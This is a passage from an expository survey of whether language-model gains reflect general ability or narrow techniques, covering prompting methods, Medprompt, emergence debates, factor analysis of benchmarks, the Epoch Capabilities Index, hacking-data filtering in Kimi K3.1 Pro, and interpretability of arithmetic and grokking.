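Models still rely on familiar facts. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tested models on database tables in which some real-world facts had been changed. GPT-5.4-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, read single values as accurately from the altered tables as from the originals. On the hardest questions, which combined several facts, its accuracy fell from 77 percent with the original tables to 58 percent with the altered ones. Larger models did better, but the gap between original and altered tables remained.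 A model that can follow a changed rule or fact in one step may thus still fall back on what it learned in training when the reasoning takes more steps.

Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, drew a much more sceptical conclusion. They tested models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro on nine kinds of puzzle and reported that performance collapsed suddenly as the puzzles grew. They assumed that genuine reasoning would get worse gradually and that a sudden collapse would be a sign of shallow rules of thumb. But their own formula for the Tower of Hanoi raises the accuracy of a single move to the power of the number of moves, which produces a sudden collapse even if accuracy per move stays the same. They also found that gains on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others, which is better evidence of narrow ability.

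It is difficult to tell whether the closed gaps reflect general improvement or targeted training. The o1 results favour general improvement, because the model got better at several unrelated oddities at once, and OpenAI had no obvious reason to train it to make acronyms from second letters. *CTE-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict how software will behave after somebody has altered it. DeepSeek V4-Flash correctly predicted 20 of 37 delayed effects with its reasoning switched off and 29 with it on. The improvement came from working through the problem when asked, not from extra practice on these particular alterations, though 37 cases is a small sample.

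Developers may have trained later models specifically for many of the older tests. McCoy and colleagues and Wu and colleagues published their problems in 2023, so those problems may be in the later models' training data. A developer can also write a program that generates unlimited base-9 additions and shift ciphers and checks the answers, which makes these tasks well suited to reinforcement learning. OpenAI used a cipher puzzle to demonstrate o1 when it launched the model. Base-9 addition was a good test of GPT-4 because hardly anyone had reason to practise it, but it became a weaker test of later models after researchers made it well known.

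## Prompts, tools and repeated sampling, 2022 to 2024: gains without retraining

Worked examples in the prompt made GPT-4 much better at base-9 addition without changing its parameters. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers found many such ways to get better answers from a model that had already been trained. Each is a single trick that anyone with access to a model can use or leave out, so outsiders could measure its effect far more directly than the effect of any part of OpenAI's training process.

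### Chain of thought

A prompt with examples normally shows only questions and answers. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the reasoning to each example. In one of their eight examples, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer explains that the cans add 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to solve a problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. It answered 27 when the examples left out the reasoning, but when they included it, the model correctly wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. The instruction "Let's think step by step" often works too, even without examples.

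The table gives scores on GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, in percent. PaLM is a family of Google models.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |
| GPT-3, tuned on instructions | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| GPT-3, tuned on instructions | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 |

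A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing more tokens gives it more computation before it answers. To test whether this alone explained why written steps help, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA, another Google model, write a row of dots before answering. It scored 6.4 percent, compared with 6.5 percent when it answered directly and 14.3 percent with written steps. Giving the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. The steps seem to work because the model can build on what it has already written.

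Prompting a model to write out its reasoning steps helps mostly with maths and logic. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found large gains on those tasks but much smaller ones elsewhere. On MMLU, the steps made almost no difference unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

### Votes, tools and programs

A model usually picks its tokens partly at random, so it can solve the same problem in several ways. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled 40 solutions to each problem, ignored the reasoning and took the most common final answer. This raised the largest PaLM model's score on GSM8K from 56.5 to 74.4 percent, but a 20-billion-parameter model's score rose only from 4.1 to 7.3 percent.

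Voting works because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If a model gives the right answer 40 percent of the time and no wrong answer more than 10 percent of the time, a vote over 40 samples will nearly always be right. But if it gives one particular wrong answer 50 percent of the time, a large enough vote will nearly always choose that answer. In *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), voting reduced the accuracy of two small model families on most of 198 hard science questions. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, so it suits numbers and multiple choice better than essays.

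A model can use an outside tool by writing a request, such as a sum for a calculator or a search query. A program carries out the request and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues from there. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained to use a calculator, a calendar, a search engine, a question-answering system and a translator. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at maths and at questions about facts and dates, but the translator hardly improved its translations. Toolformer needed some retraining, but this took only about 0.1 percent of the compute used in its original training.

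A program known as a scaffold can also call a model repeatedly and decide what to do with each response. In Tree of Thoughts, for example, the task may be to make 24 from 4, 9, 10 and 13. The program prompts the model for possible first steps, such as 10 − 4 = 6, and then prompts it to assess whether the remaining numbers are likely to make 24. It continues from the best steps and drops the rest until it finds (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). Reflexion gives the model the result of its last attempt, prompts it to describe what it should have done differently and adds the reply to the next prompt. LATS combines both methods. With LATS, GPT-3.5 did better on the HumanEval programming tasks than GPT-4 with a simple prompt, but it used about 80 times as much computation per problem as a single attempt.

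### Medprompt

In November 2023, Nori, Lee and colleagues at Microsoft combined several of these techniques to find out how well GPT-4 could do on medical exams. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (2023) calls the combined method Medprompt. GPT-4 first works through a set of practice questions with known answers, writing out its reasoning for each, and the program discards the questions it got wrong. For each new exam question, the program compares embeddings to find the five most similar remaining practice questions, and puts them in the prompt with GPT-4's reasoning and answers. GPT-4 then answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time because it slightly favours some positions, and the program takes the most common answer.

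Medprompt scored 90.2 percent on MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. GPT-4 had scored 81.4 percent with five fixed examples and no written reasoning. When Nori and colleagues added the techniques one at a time, the written reasoning added 3.4 percentage points, the examples 2.2, and the vote with shuffled options 2.2. They warned that these gains depend on the order, since a technique added late has fewer errors left to fix. Using 20 examples and 11 votes raised the score only to 90.6 percent.

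Medprompt probably accounts for slightly less than the full 8.8-point gain. A follow-up by Nori, Usuyama and colleagues (2024), *From Medprompt to o1*, mentions that Medprompt ran on GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version, while the 81.4 percent came from the original GPT-4, so some of the gain may be due to the change of model. A smaller comparison in the 2023 paper avoids much of this problem. With fixed examples and no vote, GPT-4 scored 83.8 percent when clinical experts wrote the reasoning in the examples and 86.9 percent when GPT-4 wrote it.

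The obvious rival to Medprompt was Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra training on medical questions. *Towards Expert-Level Medical Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2023) reports that it scored up to 86.5 percent on MedQA, compared with 67.2 for its predecessor. Medprompt matched or beat it on all nine medical benchmarks in the comparison, though on one it led by 82.0 to 81.8. Medprompt used one method throughout, while Med-PaLM 2's score on each benchmark was the best from several methods. Some of Med-PaLM 2's answers also took 44 calls to the model, while Medprompt used five.

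This shows that a general model without special medical training can beat a specialist model. It doesn't show that such training is useless, because the two systems started from different models and nobody gave GPT-4 the same training. Med-PaLM 2 also used elaborate prompts. Microsoft tested Medprompt only on multiple-choice questions, while Google also had doctors compare long answers to patients' questions. They preferred Med-PaLM 2's answers to those of other doctors on eight of nine criteria.

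Despite its name, Medprompt contains nothing specific to medicine. Nori and colleagues tried it on exams in electrical engineering, machine learning, philosophy, accounting, law, psychology and nursing, where it beat a plain prompt by an average of 7.3 points, compared with 7.1 on the medical benchmarks. The method therefore works across subjects, but all the tests had the same format. Medprompt also gives GPT-4 solved questions chosen for their similarity to the one it is answering, an advantage a human candidate would not have.

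### What the techniques are worth in compute

Davidson and colleagues estimated the compute-equivalent gains of such techniques from published results, without running experiments of their own. They looked for cases in which a smaller model with a technique beat a larger one without it. On one test, for instance, PaLM with 62 billion parameters and chain of thought (written steps) outscored PaLM with 540 billion parameters and no written steps. The larger model had taken about nine times as much compute to train, so the compute-equivalent gain of chain of thought on that test is roughly 9 or more.

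| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Kind of test | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | More than 26 | Language understanding | 5 to 50 times |
| Chain of thought | About 9 | School maths | Up to 10 times |
| Toolformer | More than 20 | Facts, maths and dates | About the same |
| LATS | More than 10 | Short programs | About 80 times |

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) measured each technique's gain by how much more training compute would be needed to improve performance by the same amount. Most techniques were equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and many to more than 20 times. The paper classed calculators and maths verifiers as narrow, but considered chain of thought, voting and scaffolds fairly general.

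These figures are rough, and researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the tests where it does well. Google had also trained its largest PaLM model on too little text for its size, which made it easier for the smaller model to catch up. When Davidson and colleagues re-estimated the gain from chain of thought using other models, it was only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks, and the eighth gave no meaningful result. The seven involved less maths, so the lower figures also fit the finding that written steps help mainly with calculation and logic.

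The four gains in the table can't be multiplied to get a combined gain. Their product is more than 46,000, which is implausible, and they come from different tests. Even on a single test, the product could be far too high, because techniques often fix the same mistakes. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 problems wrong, 20 through slips and 20 because it doesn't know the method. If written steps alone prevent 15 of the slips and voting alone also prevents 15, the two together can prevent at most the 20 slips. Davidson and colleagues suspected such diminishing returns but had too few studies of combinations to measure them. In the AlphaCode results, one of the six additions provided 3.8 of the total gain of 5.5 points, and the last one slightly lowered the score.

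### New ability, or ability already there?

These results could mean that the techniques add ability to the model, or that they draw out ability it already had.

The difference between large and small models favours the second reading. Eight solved problems are far too few to teach arithmetic, and they didn't help the smallest version of PaLM, even though the same examples fit in its prompt. The larger versions must have learned most of the necessary skills in pretraining. Wei and colleagues therefore called ordinary prompting "a lower bound" on what a model can do. They also mention that two of them failed to write a prompt that got a model to reverse a five-item list, but a third then wrote one that worked perfectly. Voting fits this reading too, because it can only select an answer that the model already gives fairly often.

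But written steps can add to what a model can do, as well as reveal a skill it already has. When asked to join the last letters of four words, the largest PaLM model got none right answering directly and 63 percent right with written steps, although the examples in its prompt had only two words. Similarly, a person may need paper to multiply 47 by 86, even though the paper teaches them nothing about multiplication. Tools go further, since a search engine can supply a fact that is nowhere in the model's parameters, and the ability then belongs to the whole system rather than to the model alone.

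Scaffolds are harder to classify. *ReCreate* (2026) compared five of them on 300 software problems, all using GPT-4o. The best scaffold solved 147 problems, but the five together solved 184, so the score from any single scaffold understated what GPT-4o could do. Part of that difference may be luck, though, because five attempts with the same scaffold would probably also have solved more problems than one.

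On balance, prompts and votes mostly draw out ability the model already has, while tools add to it. This makes it difficult to divide the credit between scale and tricks. Without chain of thought, PaLM's largest version scored 13 points higher on GSM8K than its smallest. Adding chain of thought to the smallest version lowered its score by 0.8 points. Making both changes raised the score by 52 points, so about 40 of those points came from the combination. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with GPT-3.5 on GSM8K has the same problem, since only GPT-4 used chain of thought.

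### What later models made unnecessary

Telling a model to think step by step was among the first techniques to lose its value, because reasoning models do so without being told. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompting Science Report 2* that the instruction gave reasoning models only marginal benefits and made them take 20 to 80 percent longer. It still improved other models modestly on average.

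Adding worked examples to a prompt can now lower a model's score. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96.0 percent on MedQA with a plain prompt, compared with Medprompt's 90.2, and adding five examples lowered its score. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (2026) likewise found that examples with written reasoning significantly worsened reasoning models' results, perhaps because the models devote effort to imitating the examples' style. The effect varies by model, however. In *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026), examples improved GPT-3.5's programming by more than ten points, did little or nothing for GPT-4o, and still helped Alibaba's Qwen models substantially.

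Voting still helped o1-preview in 2024, but it helps less when a model repeats its mistakes. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 got 97.4 percent on an official test with or without a vote over five answers, because it chose the same wrong options every time. Small models still gained 4 to 5 points from voting on a larger set of questions.

Elaborate scaffolds also matter less than they did. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved between 33.6 and 53.6 percent of a set of software problems, depending on the scaffold. With the later Claude Opus 4.5, a scaffold of about 100 lines reached 76.8 percent and a much more elaborate one reached 77.6. Even the short scaffold gives the model the tools it needs to read files and run code. The choice of scaffold can still affect which problems a model solves.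 *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 could each complete every task in a benchmark on reproducing scientific results, but only if someone picked the best scaffold for each task after seeing the results.

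## Whether scores on different tests rise together, 2022 to 2026

Writing out intermediate steps helps language models mostly with maths and logic. If models had improved mainly by collecting narrow techniques like this one, their scores on different tests should move separately, whereas a general skill would raise most scores together. Researchers first studied how single abilities change as models grow, then how the scores of many models vary across many tests.

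### Abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. It argued that such abilities couldn't be predicted just by extrapolating from smaller models. In arithmetic, a standard example, the smaller GPT-3 models got almost no four-digit additions right, and the largest did far better. This looked like evidence for separate techniques, because a model might either know how to carry a digit or not.

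Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the scoring creates most of these jumps. An answer that counts only if every step is right is exposed to the same build-up of errors as a Tower of Hanoi solution. If each of n steps is right with probability p and mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is

accuracy = pⁿ

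The table shows the result for a ten-step task. Each row stands for a larger model than the one above it.

| Chance that each step is right | Average number of wrong steps | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 2.8% |
| 80% | 2 | 10.7% |
| 90% | 1 | 34.9% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90.4% |

The first five models improve by one step each time. But the first two would probably score zero on a test of 100 questions, and someone who saw only the last column might think the ability had appeared suddenly.

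Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in another way. If a question has two options and a model's probability for the right one rises from 45 to 55 percent, its score on that question goes from zero to full marks. The Brier score, here the squared difference between 1 and the probability given to the right answer, falls only from 0.30 to 0.20.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When the researchers counted only exact answers, scores for the longer answers showed the familiar jump. When they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers instead, scores improved smoothly. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest model gave more exact answers than chance would explain.

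"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. More than 92 percent of the emergent abilities reported there appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, one for multiple choice and one for exact text. The jumps it examined in Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit. The paper also produced apparent emergent abilities in image networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

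This explains most of the 2022 examples convincingly, although the researchers acknowledge that mistakes aren't really independent. The jumps still matter, because a sum with one wrong digit is wrong and a program with one wrong line may not run. Somebody using the model would see it go from useless to useful over a fairly small range of sizes. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the paper had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence.

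Some abilities may also have a true threshold. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a Transformer can solve at a given difficulty only with a minimum number of layers, however the answers are scored. The counterexample is sound, but it doesn't show how many of the reported jumps had this cause. A model that writes out its steps may also get around such a limit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes sudden improvements on particular tasks as hard to predict from smaller models.

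The reply removes an argument that ability consists of narrow techniques, but it gives little support to the view that ability is a general skill. A smooth average can hide many sudden changes. If a test contains 1,000 kinds of question and models learn each kind abruptly, but at 1,000 different sizes, the overall score will still rise smoothly.

### OpenAI's predictions for GPT-4

OpenAI's technical report gives stronger evidence of smoothness, because the company made its predictions before it knew the results. It forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It made this forecast shortly after training began, without using any partial results.

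It also tried to predict an ability. For the programming problems of HumanEval, it used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and assumed that

−average of ln(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

Here the pass rate is the share of a model's attempts at a problem that succeed, C is the training compute, and α and k are constants fitted to the smaller models. Taking the logarithm has much the same effect as counting wrong steps instead of wrong answers. For example, suppose that ten times the compute multiplies the left side by 0.6, and that a small model solves each problem in a group 1 percent of the time. The left side is then −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. With 10, 100 and 1,000 times the compute it falls to 2.8, 1.7 and 1.0, which gives pass rates of about 6, 19 and 37 percent. The pass rate seems to take off even though the left side shrinks by the same factor each time.

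OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the curve for one group, where the prediction was very accurate. Predictions for the other groups were almost as accurate, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

This is good evidence that at least one practical ability grew predictably with scale. It is limited evidence about abilities that appear suddenly, because the method only works on problems that smaller models solve at least occasionally, and OpenAI left out the problems where a new ability would have been most surprising.

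The same report includes a misleading trend on a task called hindsight neglect. The task was a winner of the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. A typical question describes someone who takes a bet with a 94 percent chance of losing $50 and a 6 percent chance of winning $5, and happens to win. The question is whether the person made the right decision, and the correct answer is no, because the bet loses $46.70 on average. But in the worked examples in the prompt, good bets always win and bad bets always lose, so a model can wrongly learn to judge a bet by its outcome.

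Accuracy on this task fell as OpenAI's models grew, up to and including GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right. The earlier scores suggested a further decline, and the smooth loss curve did not indicate a reversal. One plausible reason for the reversal is that models become good at spotting the pattern in the examples before they become good at working out what a bet is worth.

### How factor analysis works

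Comparing many models on many tests is a more direct check. Psychologists have done this with people for over a century, and their main tool is factor analysis. The following scores are invented.

| Model | Law | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38 | 25 | 23 |
| B | 36 | 20 | 43 |
| C | 42 | 40 | 33 |
| D | 56 | 60 | 63 |
| E | 78 | 55 | 63 |

A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise and fall in exact proportion, and a correlation of 0 means that one gives no linear information about the other. In this table all three pairs of tests have a correlation of about 0.8. Factor analysis tries to explain these correlations with as few hidden quantities as possible. With one factor, it treats each score as

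score = loading × factor + a part specific to that test

once every test has been put on a common scale. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. Here, loadings of about 0.89 fit all three pairs, because 0.89 × 0.89 is roughly 0.8. The square of a loading gives the share of the variation in a test that the factor accounts for, so in this example the general factor explains about 80 percent. The rest is specific to each test, such as model B being better at coding than at anything else.

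If the models had instead acquired legal, mathematical and programming techniques independently, the correlations between test scores would be close to zero and no single factor could explain much of the variation. If maths and coding scores rose together but law scores varied independently, the analysis would need two factors.

Many studies of AI models use principal component analysis, a related method that finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation. It doesn't separate the part of a score shared across tests from the part specific to one test, so it tends to give higher percentages. On the invented table, the first component would capture 87 percent of the variation.

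### One factor or several

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Ryan Burnell and his colleagues analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three factors fitted the scores better than one. The three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling, together explained a high proportion of the variation in scores. Their sample was small, though, and the number of factors found in such a study depends partly on which tests it includes.

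David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024) studied far more models, 591 in all, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They found that scores on all 12 of their tests correlated positively. A general factor accounted for much of this, and a second, narrower factor linked tests of knowledge with tests of reading and writing. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, but with diminishing returns. They left open whether the factor represents something like intelligence or just accumulated achievement, a question close to the one people were asking about GPT-4.

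*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan et al., 2024) analyzed the benchmark scores of about 100 public models. A single component captured nearly 80 percent of the variation in scores, and the first three together captured about 97 percent. On this account, model families differ mainly in how efficiently they turn compute into those few capabilities. Using the components, Ruan and colleagues found that several supposedly emergent abilities followed smooth S-shaped curves, which they could forecast from small models alone. They could also use simpler benchmarks, which included no agent tasks, to predict accurately how well models such as GPT-4 would carry out tasks over many steps as agents.

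*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75 percent of the variation in scores, a larger share than one might expect after Burnell's result. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on that factor. The paper calls this strong evidence for a general capability, but also a weakness of current testing, since ten benchmarks that measure the same thing provide little more information than one.

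These studies show that a model's scores on different tests tend to rise together. This makes one version of the narrow view very hard to defend, the one in which models improve at law one year and at coding the next, with no connection between the two. GPT-4's own scores had already risen together, with a few exceptions such as English literature.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI used this regularity to build the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines benchmarks into one number per model, even if no single benchmark covers all the models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which sets out the method, compares it to rating chess puzzles, where the ratings of both players and puzzles depend on which players solve which puzzles.

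The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how steeply the score rises. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 130 should get 12 percent, a model at 150 should get 50 percent and a model at 170 should get 88 percent. A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes all at once, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. The zero point and the units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

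A formula with one number per model can fit well only if benchmarks mostly agree, and they do. Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models they have in common and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means both put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks from the same category, such as two maths tests, and a surprisingly close 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories.

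Epoch AI says that ten points on the ECI should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, disputes this by comparing the ECI to IQ. The step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same amount of intelligence as the step from 115 to 130, because the statistical model's assumptions determine the size of the steps. The essay adds that the ECI measures a tendency to score well across benchmarks, which is related to capability but not identical to it. The criticism seems right, but it matters more for claims about how fast models improve than for the finding that scores rise together.

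In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to examine what a single capability score leaves out. It covered benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component gave every benchmark a positive weight and captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. It was high for models that did well at operating a computer or working through long office tasks, but poorly on images, video and very hard maths. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

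Half is much less than the 75 or 80 percent in the other studies, perhaps because newer benchmarks are more varied and the models are closer in age. Even half may slightly overstate the general component. Many models had no scores on many of the tests, and Epoch AI filled in the missing scores using those of the most similar models, which tends to make data look more orderly.

The analysis describes two possible worlds. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look about the same in both. The analysis treats the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar tasks and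 its models had not become exceptional at advanced maths as a side effect. Developers' heavy spending on training material for particular industries seemed to be stronger evidence, though that training might also generalise well.

### What else could produce a general factor

A general factor summarises how models differ from each other. It doesn't follow that any one of them contains a general skill.

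Scores on different tests can rise together even if models have no general ability. Suppose language models consisted of nothing but 1,000 separate techniques, and each test needed a different 100 of them. A small model that had learned 300 techniques at random would score around 30 percent on every test, and a large one that had learned 700 would score around 70 percent. Across many such models, with different numbers of techniques, all the tests would correlate strongly and one factor would explain nearly all the variation in scores, even though no model could do anything beyond its list of techniques. The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson made a related point about human intelligence in 1916, when he showed that tests can correlate without a general ability if they draw on overlapping sets of small, independent abilities.

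In this example the factor measures how much each model has learned, which for real models depends heavily on compute and data. Height and vocabulary correlate strongly among schoolchildren of all ages, because older children have more of both, but the correlation mostly disappears among eight-year-olds. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks also depend on which models are included. One of its measures covers models from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, which differ so much in ability that almost any test will rank them in the same order. Another covers only models released since December 2024, whose order can vary much more from test to test.

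*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that factor models and the approach of Ruan and colleagues both mistake a model's size for a capability. The paper proposes a "structured capabilities model" that separates the two. This model gives a simpler account of the scores than ordinary factor analysis, and it predicts results on tasks left out of the fit better than Ruan's approach does. That is a reason to doubt that the general factor is itself a skill. But general skill could still come from size, as Branwen's scaling hypothesis says, and removing the effect of size would then remove much of the skill too.

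Shared training data has a similar effect. Laboratories train on much the same internet text, and a developer that collects more text usually gets more law, chemistry and code at once. Laboratories also watch the same benchmarks. If every laboratory works on all of them, the scores will rise together whether or not progress on one helps with another.

The tests are probably too alike as well. Most have short, definite answers that a program can check, and few require a model to decide what is worth doing. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI gave six models, including the two at the top of the ECI, some of its own staff's work, and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. As with the bar exam, high scores seem to predict less about a model's work than they would about a person's.

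Epoch AI suggested a better test, which is to find an unusual benchmark that no model has trained for and see whether scores on it follow the general component. But nobody outside the labs knows what the models have trained on, so outsiders can't easily tell which benchmarks are unusual. The altered problems of 2023 were an attempt at something similar, and GPT-4 did much worse on them than on the ordinary versions.

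### GPT-6 Astra and Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two models from 2026 show how far scores can separate, and what happens when a developer deliberately holds one of them back.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the ECI in September 2026 with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164. Epoch AI also calculates an index for each field. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 in maths but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. The 170 means that Astra did as well on maths benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 170.

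So the best model overall was not the best at everything, and OpenAI and Anthropic differed in the same way that Epoch AI had found a year earlier. This suggests that a laboratory's priorities have a lasting effect and that a model that excels at maths won't necessarily be as good at programming. But the gap between Astra's two scores is only six points, whereas the best general score had risen by 36 points since Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Almost all of Astra's advantage over the older model is common to maths and programming.

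The three-point lead in software engineering may not be reliable. Epoch AI's 90 percent confidence interval for o1's general score is almost three points wide, and a score for one field rests on fewer benchmarks. The ranking also depends on who chooses the tests. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, had Astra and Fable 5.1 tied on its coding agent index, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement called the model state-of-the-art in software engineering.

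In July 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came near the best Western models on popular benchmarks. But The Decoder reported that an independent British test found its hacking skills far behind theirs, and that it was also much weaker at maths. This pattern looks more like a set of separate skills than a general ability.

In October Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more post-training. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, this consisted of reinforcement learning across hundreds of fields at once, and the model improved in all of them. Anyone can download and modify the model, so the company removed material about cyberattacks from its training to limit misuse. It also trained a version without the cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's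 own test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, cyberattack material removed | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, nothing removed | 90.5% |

The full training added 57.2 points, and 47.7 of them, or 83 percent, remained after Moonshot removed the most relevant material. Most of the improvement apparently came from training on other material. If the model had learned hacking as a separate technique from examples of it, the released version should have stayed much closer to K3.

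The comparison slightly understates the material's importance, because scores near 100 percent have little room to rise. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. The filter may also have missed some relevant examples. Spiesberger and colleagues found that ordinary filters miss most texts that teach the same thing in different words, and a lesson on finding bugs is useful to an attacker even if it never mentions an attack. K3.1 Pro also started from K3, which could already solve a third of the tasks, so the extra training may have helped it use hacking knowledge it already had.

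The result is still better evidence of transfer than any correlation, because Moonshot changed the training material and measured the effect on the skill. It is less clear how far the transfer reaches. Breaking into software is closely related to writing and repairing it, so a model that improves at one would probably improve at the other even if its skills were fairly narrow. The same experiment with two distant subjects, such as removing all the chemistry from a model's extra training and then testing it on chemistry, would be a much better test of general problem-solving.

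## Inside the network, 2022 to 2026: rules of thumb or general procedures

Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking results suggest that skills carry over from one kind of training to another, but scores can't show how a model arrives at its answers. Two students can both get 95 percent on an addition test, one using the school method and the other using shortcuts. Interpretability researchers try to tell such cases apart by studying the calculations inside the network. They have found both shortcuts and general procedures, sometimes in nearly identical models.

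### How researchers locate a mechanism

A Transformer computes a huge number of intermediate values, called activations, between its input and its output. Many of them belong to neurons, the units of the small network inside each layer. The simplest way to study activations is with a probe, a separate program that learns to read a particular fact from them, such as the sum of two numbers. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it, so researchers also change the activations and check whether the output changes.

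Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, did this with four open models of up to 70 billion parameters. They ran a model on a problem such as "21 + 17 =" and recorded its activations. Then they ran it on "226 − 68 =", replaced one component's activations with the recorded ones, and measured how far the probabilities moved from 158 towards 38. A large shift means the component matters for the answer. Repeating this for every component reveals a circuit, the part of the network that does the task.

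In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, a few attention operations copied the numbers and the operator to the last position in the text. Neurons in the second half of the network then computed the answer there. When researchers replaced everything outside this circuit with average values, the model kept 96 percent of its performance.

### A network that stopped memorising

The clearest example of a general procedure comes from a tiny network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer Transformer on modular addition, in which numbers start again from zero on reaching a limit, here 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. The network trained on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others, so it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training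 data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 percent. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

Nanda and colleagues worked out the method from the network's parameters. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. It does this on five circles at once and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

score(c) = sum of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113) for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

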